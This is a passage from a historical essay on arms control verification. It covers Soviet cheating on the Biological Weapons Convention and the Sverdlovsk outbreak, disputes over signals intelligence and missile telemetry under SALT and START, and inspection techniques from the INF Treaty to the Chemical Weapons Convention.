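When the Soviet Union ratified the Convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons. Two years earlier the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had secretly ordered a large expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. The programme's new central organization, Biopreparat, was officially a civilian agency for medicines and biotechnology, but the Defence Ministry was the sole customer for its weapons work and supplied many of its key staff.

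According to estimates from NTI, the whole programme employed about 65,000 people at its height. Between 30,000 and 40,000 worked for Biopreparat, including about 9,000 leading scientists and engineers. The Defence Ministry employed about 15,000 in its own institutes and controlled the stockpile. Another 10,000 worked under the Agriculture Ministry on diseases of crops and livestock. The programme cost between 100 and 200 million roubles a year.

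Biopreparat had about 38 sites by 1990, not all of which did weapons work. It also did real pharmaceutical research, which gave its scientists a reason to buy equipment and meet foreign colleagues. It hid its weapons work behind layers of cover stories, which officials called legends. The outermost legend presented an institute as a civilian laboratory, and according to CISSM about 15% of the work was in fact civilian. Employees with some clearance were told that the secret part was defence against germ attack. Only those with the highest clearance were officially told that they were developing weapons. At Vector, a large virus institute in Siberia, this group was 30 of the 4,200 staff.

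The 30 cannot have been the only ones who understood what the work was for. Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist in the programme, said that even a beginner would have seen it. But under this system most employees knew nothing definite that they could report, and they had an innocent explanation to repeat. When *Pravda* announced that the Convention had entered into force, it did not print the articles that banned the weapons and required their destruction. Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the treaty.

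CISSM reports that by 1990 only four Soviet leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev, knew everything about the programme. The Foreign Ministry, which had to defend Soviet compliance abroad, struggled to get information from the military.

Sources disagree about how useful the weapons were. NTI describes a doctrine for attacking enemy cities with biological weapons alongside nuclear ones, but its account relies heavily on a defector, Ken Alibek. CISSM's slides reject the claim that intercontinental missiles were ready to carry biological weapons, and say that nobody outside Russia knows what the Soviet military planned to do with its stockpile. Every agent in that stockpile came from the older programme. The genetically engineered agents were ready only around 1990, when the Soviet Union was falling apart.

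### Why Moscow cheated

Soviet scientists were part of the reason the weapons programme expanded. Stalin had suppressed genetics, and by 1970 Soviet biology was far behind the West. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. Vladimir Pasechnik, the programme's first defector, described a memorandum in which Ovchinnikov urged the leadership to apply the new biology to weapons. Pasechnik had not read it but had heard about it from friends in the Academy of Sciences. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists he and a colleague interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate of the expansion.

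Soviet generals believed that the military balance favoured the United States, and they did not trust Nixon. They also worried about China, whose forces their troops had fought in 1969 along a very long border. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories and complained that the tour was superficial. The conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, so the buildings still looked much as the army had left them. Seeing that these laboratories were empty could not prove that the Americans had no others.

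American intelligence may have encouraged this distrust. From about 1965 the United States used double agents to mislead the Soviet Union about its biological weapons. At first they gave false information about which biological agents the United States had chosen. CISSM reports that after Nixon's announcement they also claimed the United States had kept a secret offensive programme. The operation continued until mid-1971, when an FBI briefing told State Department officials about it and one of them alerted the White House staff. By then American diplomats were negotiating the ban.

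Soviet leaders decided to expand their programme between 1969 and 1972, which fits the view that the deception helped persuade them. The KGB also told weapons scientists for years that the Americans were cheating. But according to the slides, the false reports are not mentioned in any of the available Politburo papers or any known version of the scientists' memorandum, and no former insider had heard of them. The KGB never showed the scientists any evidence, and it would have had good reason to accuse the Americans in any case.

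Most Soviet records remain closed, so the missing mention does not rule out the deception as a cause. On present evidence it was at most a contributing one, because the scientists' campaign for money and the military's fears would have pushed in the same direction without it. The deception was still a remarkable risk for the United States to take. Without inspections, Moscow had to judge American compliance largely from its own intelligence, and the United States was giving Soviet intelligence false information that it was violating the ban.

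### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in the industrial city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. At least 77 fell ill, and between 66 and 68 died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it by eating or handling an infected animal. But American and British intelligence already suspected Compound 19, a military site in the city, and thought the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

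The Carter and Reagan administrations raised the outbreak with Moscow six or seven times. According to CISSM, Soviet diplomats answered that the questions were harming the Convention and destroying détente. In 1988 a senior Soviet health official, Pyotr Burgasov, was still telling foreign audiences that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

In 1992, after the Soviet Union had ended, the Russian government let Meselson bring a team of scientists to the city. They interviewed survivors and victims' families and worked out where the victims had been in the daytime shortly before the outbreak. Most of the locations fell within a narrow strip that ran south from the military compound, in the direction the wind blew on 2 April. Livestock had died in several villages farther along the same line. Bad meat was unlikely to have produced this pattern, because people buy meat in markets and carry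 it home all over a city. The team concluded that the compound had released anthrax into the air, and NTI describes this explanation as generally accepted.

Sverdlovsk shows how little outsiders could prove about biological weapons, even after an accident that killed dozens of people. The decisive evidence was in the city from the first week, in hospital records and relatives' memories, but the Soviet government controlled access to it for thirteen years.

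American officials made their own case harder to believe by adding a doubtful charge to a correct one. From 1984 the US government formally and correctly accused Moscow of keeping an offensive biological programme. In the same finding, quoted in Ford's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), it also accused the Soviets of involvement in making and using toxin weapons. These were fungal poisons supposedly used in Southeast Asia, and according to CISSM's slides, the Soviet programme never produced them.

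### Defectors and an admission

Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. His account showed Western intelligence that it had badly underestimated the programme. In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors confronted the Soviet government privately, because their own governments did not want to weaken Gorbachev. Gorbachev and his foreign minister denied everything. When Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director, delivered a draft of the official reply to the Foreign Ministry, the deputy minister Victor Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

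Soviet leaders had been discussing the weapons among themselves for several years. Papers kept by Vitaly Kataev, a Communist Party defence official, show that by November 1986 the Politburo was setting a timetable to destroy the stockpile and the machines that filled the bombs. It expected a treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors into the country. The military and Biopreparat were supposed to finish in 18 months, but they won repeated extensions into 1990, while advanced research continued.

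This order is some of the best evidence that any outside restraint affected the Soviet programme before Pasechnik's defection, and the restraint came from the prospect of inspection under a different treaty. The order would have removed the most incriminating objects but left the laboratories, which could pass for civilian ones, so it did not amount to a decision to comply.

Boris Yeltsin made the first public admission of the violation in January 1992, shortly before a visit to the United States, when he referred to "a lag in implementing" the Convention. In April he issued a decree forbidding work that violated it. Leitenberg credits the admission mainly to Pasechnik and the years of American and British pressure that followed his defection. The US Senate had also made money for dismantling Soviet weapons conditional on a commitment to comply with arms control agreements. Alibek defected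 later in 1992, too late to influence the admission, but his evidence supplied much of what outsiders now know about the programme. The United States concluded in January 1993 that the violation had lasted until at least March 1992. Visits to Russian sites and later attempts to add inspection to the Convention did not fully establish what Russia had kept.

Coe and Vaynman's model helps explain why the violation lasted so long. Fourteen and a half years passed between the Convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection, which suggests a chance of conclusive exposure of around 7% a year, though a single case is a poor basis for a rate. In the worked example in the first section, a closed agreement on a weapon that stayed hidden needed a 57% chance of detection in each period. The numbers in that example were invented, but Western intelligence would have fallen well short even if it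 had been two or three times as likely to expose the violation. The Soviet Union also had little to lose if it was caught, since the United States had no plans to rearm. Both conditions had changed by 1992, when the West had a well-placed witness and Russia needed Western money.

### Counting programmes before and after the ban

The American researcher Seth Carus made the most careful count of state programmes. As Cross and Klotz summarize it, Carus found 15 countries that had a biological weapons programme at some time between 1915 and 2015, four that probably did and four that possibly did. Most of the known programmes were small, unsophisticated and over within a few years. The evidence for some of them comes from a single source.

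Carus found that the number of active biological weapons programmes rose from none in 1920 to possibly as many as eight in 1990, the highest number for any year, even though the Convention had been in force for 15 years. Leitenberg reports that half a dozen or more countries decided to develop biological weapons between the early 1970s and the end of the 1980s, including Iraq, which had signed the Convention but not ratified it. Almost all the countries that once had offensive programmes have since abandoned them, but much of that decline followed the end of the Cold War, Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the fall of apartheid.

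These totals cannot show how many programmes there would have been without a treaty. Many more countries developed a modern pharmaceutical industry after 1972 and so became able to make such weapons, but only a small fraction of the countries that could make them tried. The totals also count a handful of scientists making poisons for a secret service the same as the Soviet programme, which had 65,000 people.

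The clearest change is that no government has openly claimed biological weapons as a legitimate part of its arsenal since the Convention entered into force. Before then, Voroshilov boasted of Soviet readiness in 1938, the United States published material on its agents in the 1960s, and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, reportedly hinted at a biological capability in 1970. Egypt has never declared a stockpile, according to the Arms Control Association, and it has signed the Convention without ratifying it. A state that hides its biological weapons completely cannot use them to deter anyone and can hardly train ordinary troops to use them. But secrecy also protects a surprise attack, so the ban left the most dangerous use of these weapons in place.

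### Whether states gave up anything they wanted

Cross and Klotz argue that almost all countries accept the ban because they think biological weapons have no military use. The weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may harm the attacker's own side. Most governments that built them wanted to be able to retaliate against a biological attack, and those that acquired nuclear weapons had a more reliable way to do that. Governments lost little by renouncing biological weapons and won some goodwill.

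The British and American programmes fit this argument fairly well. Both governments reviewed how useful the weapons were and stopped before there was a treaty, so the Convention cannot have caused either decision. Britain did not announce that it had stopped, so it cannot have done so to win praise.

The word "useless" is too broad, though. Meselson's advice rested on the danger that biological weapons would be very useful to countries without nuclear arms. The American programme had just become technically successful when Nixon ended it. A better description is that a nuclear-armed country gained little from these weapons itself and had a strong interest in discouraging others from getting them. A general ban served that interest better than a quiet withdrawal would have.

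It is harder to argue that the Soviet Union saw no use for biological weapons, because it expanded its programme despite having thousands of nuclear warheads. Institutional momentum may explain some of the expansion, since even the Defence Ministry was not enthusiastic about the new genetic research, according to CISSM. But the Soviet Union maintained such a large organization for two decades, at considerable diplomatic risk, and this is strong evidence that far from everyone thought the weapons were useless.

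South Africa shows how a state's judgement of biological weapons can change. It ratified the Convention in 1975, and two years later its leading defence chemist, Jean de Villiers, advised that biological warfare was neither a threat nor an advantage to the country, partly because strong sunlight would weaken the agents. He made an exception for "severely limited and clandestine situations". In 1981, as resistance to apartheid grew, the government set up Project Coast, which supplied biological agents to covert units for assassinations. The programme ran until 1993, despite the Convention and the finding that the weapons were useless in battle.

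There is also evidence that the norm mattered, some of it from before the Convention. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union, China and North Korea accused the United States of spreading disease in the Korean War. Soviet documents from 1953, published decades later, show that officials in Moscow knew the charges were fraudulent. They would have had little reason to invent such charges unless they expected people around the world to find germ warfare especially shameful. The Soviet Union's later efforts to hide its own programme, even from most of the people working in it, suggest that it feared the same reaction.

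The American response to Soviet cheating supports the same conclusion, although less clearly. From 1984 the United States officially believed that the Soviet Union was making biological weapons, and in 1989 it learned that the programme was far larger than it had thought. It pressed Moscow to stop but did not resume its own production. A government that considered the weapons useless would have done the same, and no known record shows American officials wanting to rearm but holding back because of the treaty.

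## 1972–2026: signals intelligence, which treaties protected more than they limited

The missile agreements of 1972 depended on each side's ability to spy on the other, so the two governments agreed to protect some of that spying. Much of it was signals intelligence, the interception of electronic signals such as radio messages, phone calls and the data a missile sends back during a test. Governments have tried to limit signals intelligence less often than they have tried to protect it, and with less success.

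### What publication costs a codebreaker

A codebreaking agency can usually admit that it exists without much harm. It loses far more if a target learns which ciphers the agency can read, because the target can replace them. Britain revealed to the Soviet Union three times in seven years that it could read Soviet ciphers.

In August 1920 Prime Minister David Lloyd George let newspapers print decrypted Soviet messages, hoping to embarrass Moscow into better behaviour. According to Bokša, in *The evolution of the British secret service*, Soviet radio traffic had disappeared by December, and it returned in March 1921 in a more secure cipher. Britain's codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, broke the new cipher within weeks and warned the cabinet that "if intelligence is used for publicity it will be lost to us". In 1923 the government revealed its access again in a protest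 note to the Soviet foreign minister. The codebreakers needed several months to break the next cipher.

On 12 May 1927 police raided the London offices of Arcos, a Soviet trading company, in search of secret documents allegedly stolen from the War Office. The raid embarrassed the government, which then published intercepted Soviet telegrams to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927* calls the publication counter-productive, because the Soviets switched to encryption that Britain could not break.

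The new method was the one-time pad. The sender turns the message into digits and adds a random digit from a printed page to each one, dropping any tens. If the message digit is 7 and the pad digit is 5, the sender transmits 2. Anyone who intercepts the 2 learns nothing about the message digit, because all ten pad digits are equally likely and each would imply a different message digit. The recipient subtracts the pad digits using an identical page. The cipher is unbreakable as long as the digits are random and nobody uses a page twice. If two messages are encrypted with the same page, codebreakers can subtract one encrypted message from the other, which cancels the pad, and work on the difference between the original messages.

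Historians disagree about how much Britain lost in 1927. Alastair Denniston, who ran the codebreaking agency, wrote bitterly that the government had compromised the agency's work "beyond question". The historian Christopher Andrew, whom Bokša cites, concluded that Britain could read almost no high-grade Soviet diplomatic traffic for the next twenty years. Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, disputes this. Decrypts released since the 1980s show that Britain kept reading Soviet messages to and from China, Persia and Afghanistan until about 1933. Ferris argues that Britain lost access to Soviet traffic in London mainly because it expelled the Soviet trade delegation, which left little to intercept. Ferris has the stronger evidence, since the decrypts survive and Denniston was writing from memory in 1944. Publication prompted Moscow to change its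 ciphers but did less damage than Denniston believed.

A similar leak reached Germany in the same year. *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), an internal history from the US National Security Agency, describes how Admiral Reginald Hall, Britain's wartime head of naval intelligence, let an American lawyer read more than 10,000 decrypted German messages in 1925. The lawyer, Amos Peaslee, was suing Germany over wartime sabotage in the United States. He copied 264 of the messages and gave them to the German government in March 1927. Within weeks the German army and foreign office began urgent work on better ciphers, including a stronger version of the Enigma machine.

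Captured German documents support the timing, but an agency that depends on secrecy has an interest in this conclusion. Winston Churchill revealed in 1923 that Britain had obtained a German naval codebook, and the German navy was using Enigma by 1926. The decrypts probably sped up a change that had already begun. British codebreakers could not have seen the damage at the time, because nothing in German radio traffic changed until years later.

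The United States took a smaller risk when it revealed intercepted communications of Soviet pilots in 1983, because it could probably replace the source. American diplomats played the recordings to the UN Security Council after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing 269 people. Green and Long add that the Soviet air defence forces were slow-moving and politically powerful, and were likely to resist an overhaul of their communications. They contrast this with CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme from the same period for interfering with Soviet military command systems. The United States kept it hidden because Soviet engineers could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

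### A right to watch

Codebreakers had helped diplomats negotiate arms limits since the 1920s. The United States read Japan's diplomatic messages during the Washington naval conference, and at London in 1930 Britain could read most of what the delegations sent home. The treaties of 1972 gave some kinds of spying legal protection.

The new rule appeared in Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. The article, which Krepon quotes, allowed each party to check compliance by national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law" and forbade the other to interfere. SALT I contained the same rule, along with the ban on hiding submarines from satellites. The rule covered satellites in orbit and listening posts outside the other side's territory, but not spy flights over that territory, secret agents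 or hidden microphones.

Neither treaty listed the sensors it protected, so neither government had to disclose which ones it had or how well they worked. This made the rule easy to accept but hard to test. No one has shown that either country destroyed the other's satellites, but both could have retaliated in kind, so they had reason to hold back even without the treaties. In the mid-1980s the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* accused the Soviet Union of jamming American satellites during missile tests. The foundation was campaigning for an American anti-satellite weapon, and its accusation relied on unnamed intelligence experts.

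### What a missile broadcasts

The longest dispute about the rule concerned telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios back during a test flight. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a missile typically transmitted data such as speed, acceleration, fuel consumption and warhead release over 40 to 60 channels. Engineers needed these data to judge the test, and foreign listening posts could record them too.

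SALT II, signed in 1979, made some of these measurements legally important. It allowed each side one new type of light land-based missile and counted a missile as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed from an existing type's by more than 5%. Throw-weight is the total weight of the warheads, the device that releases them and any decoys. On existing types with a single warhead and an aiming device, the warhead and its casing had to make up at least half the throw-weight, because otherwise the owner might quickly add more warheads.

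Satellites cannot weigh a warhead, but telemetry can help. If an engine pushes with a steady force, the acceleration rises when the missile drops some of its mass. Ignoring the fuel burned in between,

share of mass released = 1 − (acceleration before / acceleration after)

Suppose the last section of the missile accelerates at 2 metres per second squared while carrying the warhead and at 4 after releasing it. The warhead was then half the combined mass, the minimum the rule allows. If the acceleration rises only to 3.2, the warhead was 37.5% of the mass and the missile breaks the rule. Encrypting the acceleration channel hides both accelerations.

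American intelligence agencies wanted a complete ban on encrypting telemetry, but the Carter administration decided against one because it would have restricted American tests too. The administration was also reluctant to discuss telemetry in detail, since its questions would have shown what it could intercept. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans wanted military secrets unrelated to the treaty. The compromise left each side free to encrypt except "whenever such denial impedes verification", according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT II Text*.

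The treaty did not say which channels verification required. Two heavily encrypted Soviet tests, on 29 July and 21 December 1978, had already shown why this mattered. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance gave the Soviet ambassador a note citing both tests as examples of what the treaty should forbid. The ambassador accepted the note, but Moscow would not directly acknowledge that such encryption would be a violation. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American negotiator who disliked the treaty called the arrangement a "Catch 22". He complained that the Soviets promised to leave any data relevant to the treaty unencrypted, then kept out of the treaty the provisions he wanted.

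From 1981 the Soviet Union encrypted much of the telemetry from its new missiles. Estimates of the encrypted share range from 30% to 98%. When the Reagan administration complained in 1983, Soviet officials offered to discuss the matter if the Americans would name the channels they needed. The Americans replied that Moscow already knew which ones. In January 1984 Reagan reported to Congress that the encryption violated SALT II (Reagan Library 1984). Because the treaty was unratified, he treated encryption after 1981 as a breach of a political commitment only.

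The Federation of American Scientists thought the violation finding was probably justified but the military danger small, because the United States also monitored the tests with radars, ships and satellites. A press account in CIA files quotes an official report that found no alternative source of data for three new Soviet missiles. The two claims partly concern different things, since satellites could count missiles without telemetry but analysts needed it to measure throw-weight precisely. The Federation also argued that naming the channels would do little harm, since the Soviets had already encrypted them. This was reasonable, although Moscow could still have learned from a full list which of its other channels the Americans could not use.

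### START's recordings and their decline

START, signed in 1991, opened almost all telemetry channels, so the two sides did not have to settle which ones mattered. The Americans therefore no longer had to reveal which signals their own listening posts could pick up. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the testing side had 50 days after each flight test to hand over recordings of everything the missile had broadcast. It also supplied the format of the data, the conversion factors for the most important measurements and a profile of the missile's acceleration. Each side could buy the other's playback equipment.

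The exceptions were narrow. Each side could encrypt part of the data from tests of retired missile types and from two tests a year of one existing type, but never the data on how the rocket stages worked. It could also store measurements in a recoverable capsule while hot gas around the falling warhead blocked radio signals. The testing side did not have to explain the format of data broadcast by the warhead's casing, which helped protect sensitive details.

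Both governments also said they would stop encrypting and jamming test data 120 days after signature, well before the treaty took effect. This contrasts with their conduct in the early 1980s and is one of the clearer cases in which a rule about signals intelligence helped change what governments did. The end of the Cold War made the change easier, and the treaty gave both sides a detailed routine to follow.

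New START required much less. The State Department's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010) said that telemetry was unnecessary for checking compliance because the treaty did not limit throw-weight or new types of missile. The parties agreed to exchange recordings from an equal number of launches, up to five a year, and each side chose which of its own launches to include. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, objected that they had settled on only one exchange for the year, that Russia would probably choose an old missile, and that it could encrypt its other tests. This was a fair criticism of how much the exchanges would reveal about new Russian missiles, but checking the treaty's limits did not require that knowledge.

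Even this telemetry exchange stopped after Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), Russia refused in 2024 to discuss which launches to cover, so neither side handed over any recordings. The Diplomat (2025) proposed a telemetry exchange between the United States and China as a modest first step, since the two have no formal arms control agreement.

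### Rules against spying on diplomats and friends

The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations is the main treaty that restricts spying in peacetime. It bars the host country from entering, searching or seizing an embassy's buildings, archives or official correspondence. It also requires diplomats to gather information only by lawful means.

Governments on both sides of the Cold War regularly broke these rules. In 1984 American technicians found Soviet listening devices inside electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow, and the United States dug a tunnel under the Soviet embassy in Washington. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. The usual penalty is expulsion. A host can expel a diplomat without giving a reason, so it can punish a spy without revealing how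 it caught one.

Courts have occasionally gone further. In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Australia not to interfere with communications between Timor-Leste and its lawyers, after Australian agents had seized documents from one of the lawyers. But the order covered only one dispute between the two countries.

Intelligence services also have informal understandings. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share signals intelligence and generally avoid targeting one another's citizens. However, an American document that Edward Snowden leaked shows that the NSA reserved the right to target British citizens without Britain's consent. Rival services have exchanged captured spies since 1962, and the most recent large exchange was in 2024. These exchanges make spying less dangerous for spies, so they hardly discourage it.

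Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked his documents in 2013. That August, six weeks before a German election, Chancellor Angela Merkel's chief of staff announced that Washington had offered a "no-spy" agreement. In October the German government confronted the United States with evidence that the NSA had monitored Merkel's phone. Talks on the agreement failed early in 2014, and President Barack Obama said that the United States had no such agreement with any country.

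A promise would have been hard to check, since Germany could not have known whom the NSA was targeting without seeing the agency's most secret lists. Other allies would also have asked for the same terms. Germany's position weakened in 2015, when German media reported that the country's foreign intelligence service had spied on friendly governments and helped the NSA do so.

### Limits that governments set for themselves

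In January 2014 Obama issued PPD-28, a presidential directive that gave foreigners some privacy protection from American signals intelligence. It required collection to be "as tailored as feasible" and limited the use of data collected in bulk to six purposes, including counterterrorism and cybersecurity. It also banned collecting trade secrets to help American companies, a limit that China also accepted in its 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft. Obama separately promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security reason.

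Commercial pressure then led the United States to tighten its rules further. European companies may send personal data to another country only if that country protects the data adequately, and in 2020 the European Court of Justice struck down the agreement that allowed transfers to the United States. The judges found that PPD-28 gave Europeans no rights they could enforce against the American authorities. In October 2022 President Joe Biden replaced most of the directive with Executive Order 14086, which required surveillance to be necessary and proportionate to one of twelve objectives. It also set up a review court whose decisions bind the intelligence agencies. The European Commission approved a new data agreement on this basis in July 2023.

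The EU's General Court rejected the first legal challenge to the agreement in September 2025, and the French politician who had brought the case appealed. Oversight of the agreement had already weakened that January, when President Donald Trump removed three members of an independent privacy board that reviews the new system, leaving too few for it to take formal decisions. A president can also amend or revoke an executive order without asking Congress or any foreign government.

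In 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the constitution protects foreigners abroad from surveillance by the German state. The ruling required parliament to write a new intelligence law with stronger supervision.

There is little sign that the new limits reduced total collection. Under Section 702, a law that lets American agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies, the government's reported number of targets more than tripled while the limits were in force, from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 292,000 in 2024. Targets are an imperfect measure of collection, because one person may produce far more data than another and more people now use American services.

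Obama's promise about allied leaders had a narrower effect. The United States reportedly stopped monitoring Merkel and several others but continued to monitor Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. American documents leaked in 2023 appeared to draw on intercepted conversations among South Korean officials, though Seoul said much of the material was false. The new rules gave lawyers and review bodies more say over how agencies chose targets and kept data. Outsiders cannot tell how many requests those reviewers turned down, so the rules may have limited spying more than is publicly known.

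### The case for letting rivals spy

Arms control gives governments a reason to oppose large cuts in spying, because an agreement is only as good as each side's intelligence. A government that cannot see its rival's forces may prepare for the worst. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful. President Lyndon Johnson said privately in 1967 that the earlier guesses had been far off and had led the United States to build things it did not need. Better information did not stop the arms race, however, and the United States still built a large missile force after 1961.

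Spying can also make a rival more afraid. In the early 1980s the KGB ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Because Moscow had asked for alarming details, many officers reported ones they did not believe. American tracking of Soviet missile submarines could have helped the United States destroy them in a war. The argument that intelligence is stabilising is strongest for satellites that count weapons or warn of an attack, and weakest for intelligence that helps one side strike first.

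The 1972 rule against interfering with national technical means of verification protected the more useful kind of signals intelligence. Its successor lapsed with New START in February 2026, and Russia's pledge to keep that treaty's central limits does not replace it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if a warning satellite stops working, analysts could now suspect that an attack has begun. A US–Soviet agreement from 1971, which has no expiry date, requires each side to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war, but it does not forbid the interference. CSIS's *A New Era* cites a 2025 US intelligence assessment that Russia is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon for use against other satellites.

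## 1987–2026: inspections designed to reveal only compliance

Unlike satellites and listening posts, inspectors can see inside a sealed missile canister or a chemical plant, but they may also learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Since 1987 negotiators and physicists have tried to avoid this by designing inspections that reveal only whether a state is complying.

### One warhead or three

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to convert some bases for the SS-20, a banned missile, into bases for the SS-25, a legal missile with a longer range. Both travelled in sealed canisters, and American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. Opening every canister would have exposed a modern missile that the treaty did not cover.

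The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons that pass through the canister, so a detector outside can tell the two missiles apart. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both types at Soviet bases, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became benchmarks. In later inspections, a canister passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark; otherwise the Soviet side had to open it. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened regardless of the readings, which guarded against tricks such as removing two warheads from an SS-20.

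The margin was wide, but the test only had to distinguish one warhead from three, and a neutron count reveals little about a warhead's design. The inspection rules in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* limited what else inspectors could see. They could look only into spaces large enough to hold a banned item. If they wanted a photograph, their escorts took it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. The two countries could also remove the warheads before destroying the missiles. A Sandia laboratory paper, *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, notes that the neutron test was the only check in the treaty that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons.

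### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and now assembled SS-25s, which had a stage of similar size. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gates around the clock, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Utah. The Americans also installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage.

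In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to the CargoScan X-ray machine's magnetic tape storage, operating procedures and safety. The concern about tape was reasonable, since a stored X-ray image could contain more than the two measurements the treaty required. On 9 March they sent three missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans X-ray them, although they opened one canister. Secretary of State James Baker protested, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. The Federation of American Scientists reports that CargoScan was working under revised procedures by the end of the month.

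By the end of May 1991 both countries had destroyed all their declared missiles, and each had used its full quota of 60 short-notice inspections. This is strong evidence of changed behaviour, although much of the detail comes from an official history by Harahan (1993), who worked for the American inspection agency. The inspections covered declared sites and ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new banned cruise missile, which American intelligence had found without inspectors. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

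### Proving that an object is not nuclear

The START treaty of 1991 required inspectors to check how many warheads a missile carried without seeing them. The host removed the missile's nose cone and put a cover over each warhead, and the inspectors counted the covers. Each side could request up to ten of these inspections a year. The National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons* calculates that if a country had put extra warheads on 100 of its 500 missiles, ten random inspections, covering only 2% of the missiles, would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of those 100.

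Sometimes the host said that an object was not a warhead at all. Rules agreed in 1995, in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, set out how to prove it. The host's staff operated a neutron detector while the inspectors watched. They took two readings of the natural background, at least ten metres from the object, and averaged them to get B. They then took two readings close to the object. It counted as non-nuclear if their average was no higher than

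B + 4√B

If the background is 100 neutron counts, the limit is 140. Counts vary randomly by about their square root, or 10 here, so a harmless object would exceed the limit only about once in 30,000 tests. To check that a container was not blocking neutrons, the host's staff put a weak neutron source inside and compared readings with and without the container wall in the way.

The test avoided the hardest problem because measuring a harmless object reveals nothing about a warhead. But a weapon without plutonium might pass, because highly enriched uranium emits very few neutrons.

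Both sides had to trust the radiation detector. The host received a sample and had 30 days to approve or reject it. It could also partly dismantle the sets meant for inspections, which were then kept in tamper-proof containers at the inspectors' point of entry. The inspectors chose a set and tested it with a neutron source of known strength. The two countries used an American detector developed for the INF Treaty for about thirty years. By the end, engineers were calling retired suppliers for spare parts, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*. Russia examined the replacement for 30 days before approving it. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

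### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers weapons that a state could hide in almost any chemical plant or military depot. Members must declare their chemical weapons, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared sites. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. If a member suspects a violation elsewhere, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse.

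The request names the site and the suspected violation. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to block it, which takes a three-quarters majority. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can propose a different boundary for the inspection, but it must start recording vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival. It must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of that arrival. They can then stay for up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

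Inside, the host can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove documents, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned chemicals are present, so inspectors could test a workshop for nerve agent without learning the recipe for an aircraft coating. It can ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their concern another way.

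No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. One reason is that a search that found nothing would help the suspected state. That state has about a day before it must record departing vehicles and five days before it must admit inspectors. Chemical traces might survive a clean-up, but the state could remove shells and documents by lorry. The accuser may also have to reveal intelligence to justify its request, and the suspected state could respond by demanding access to one of the accuser's secret sites.

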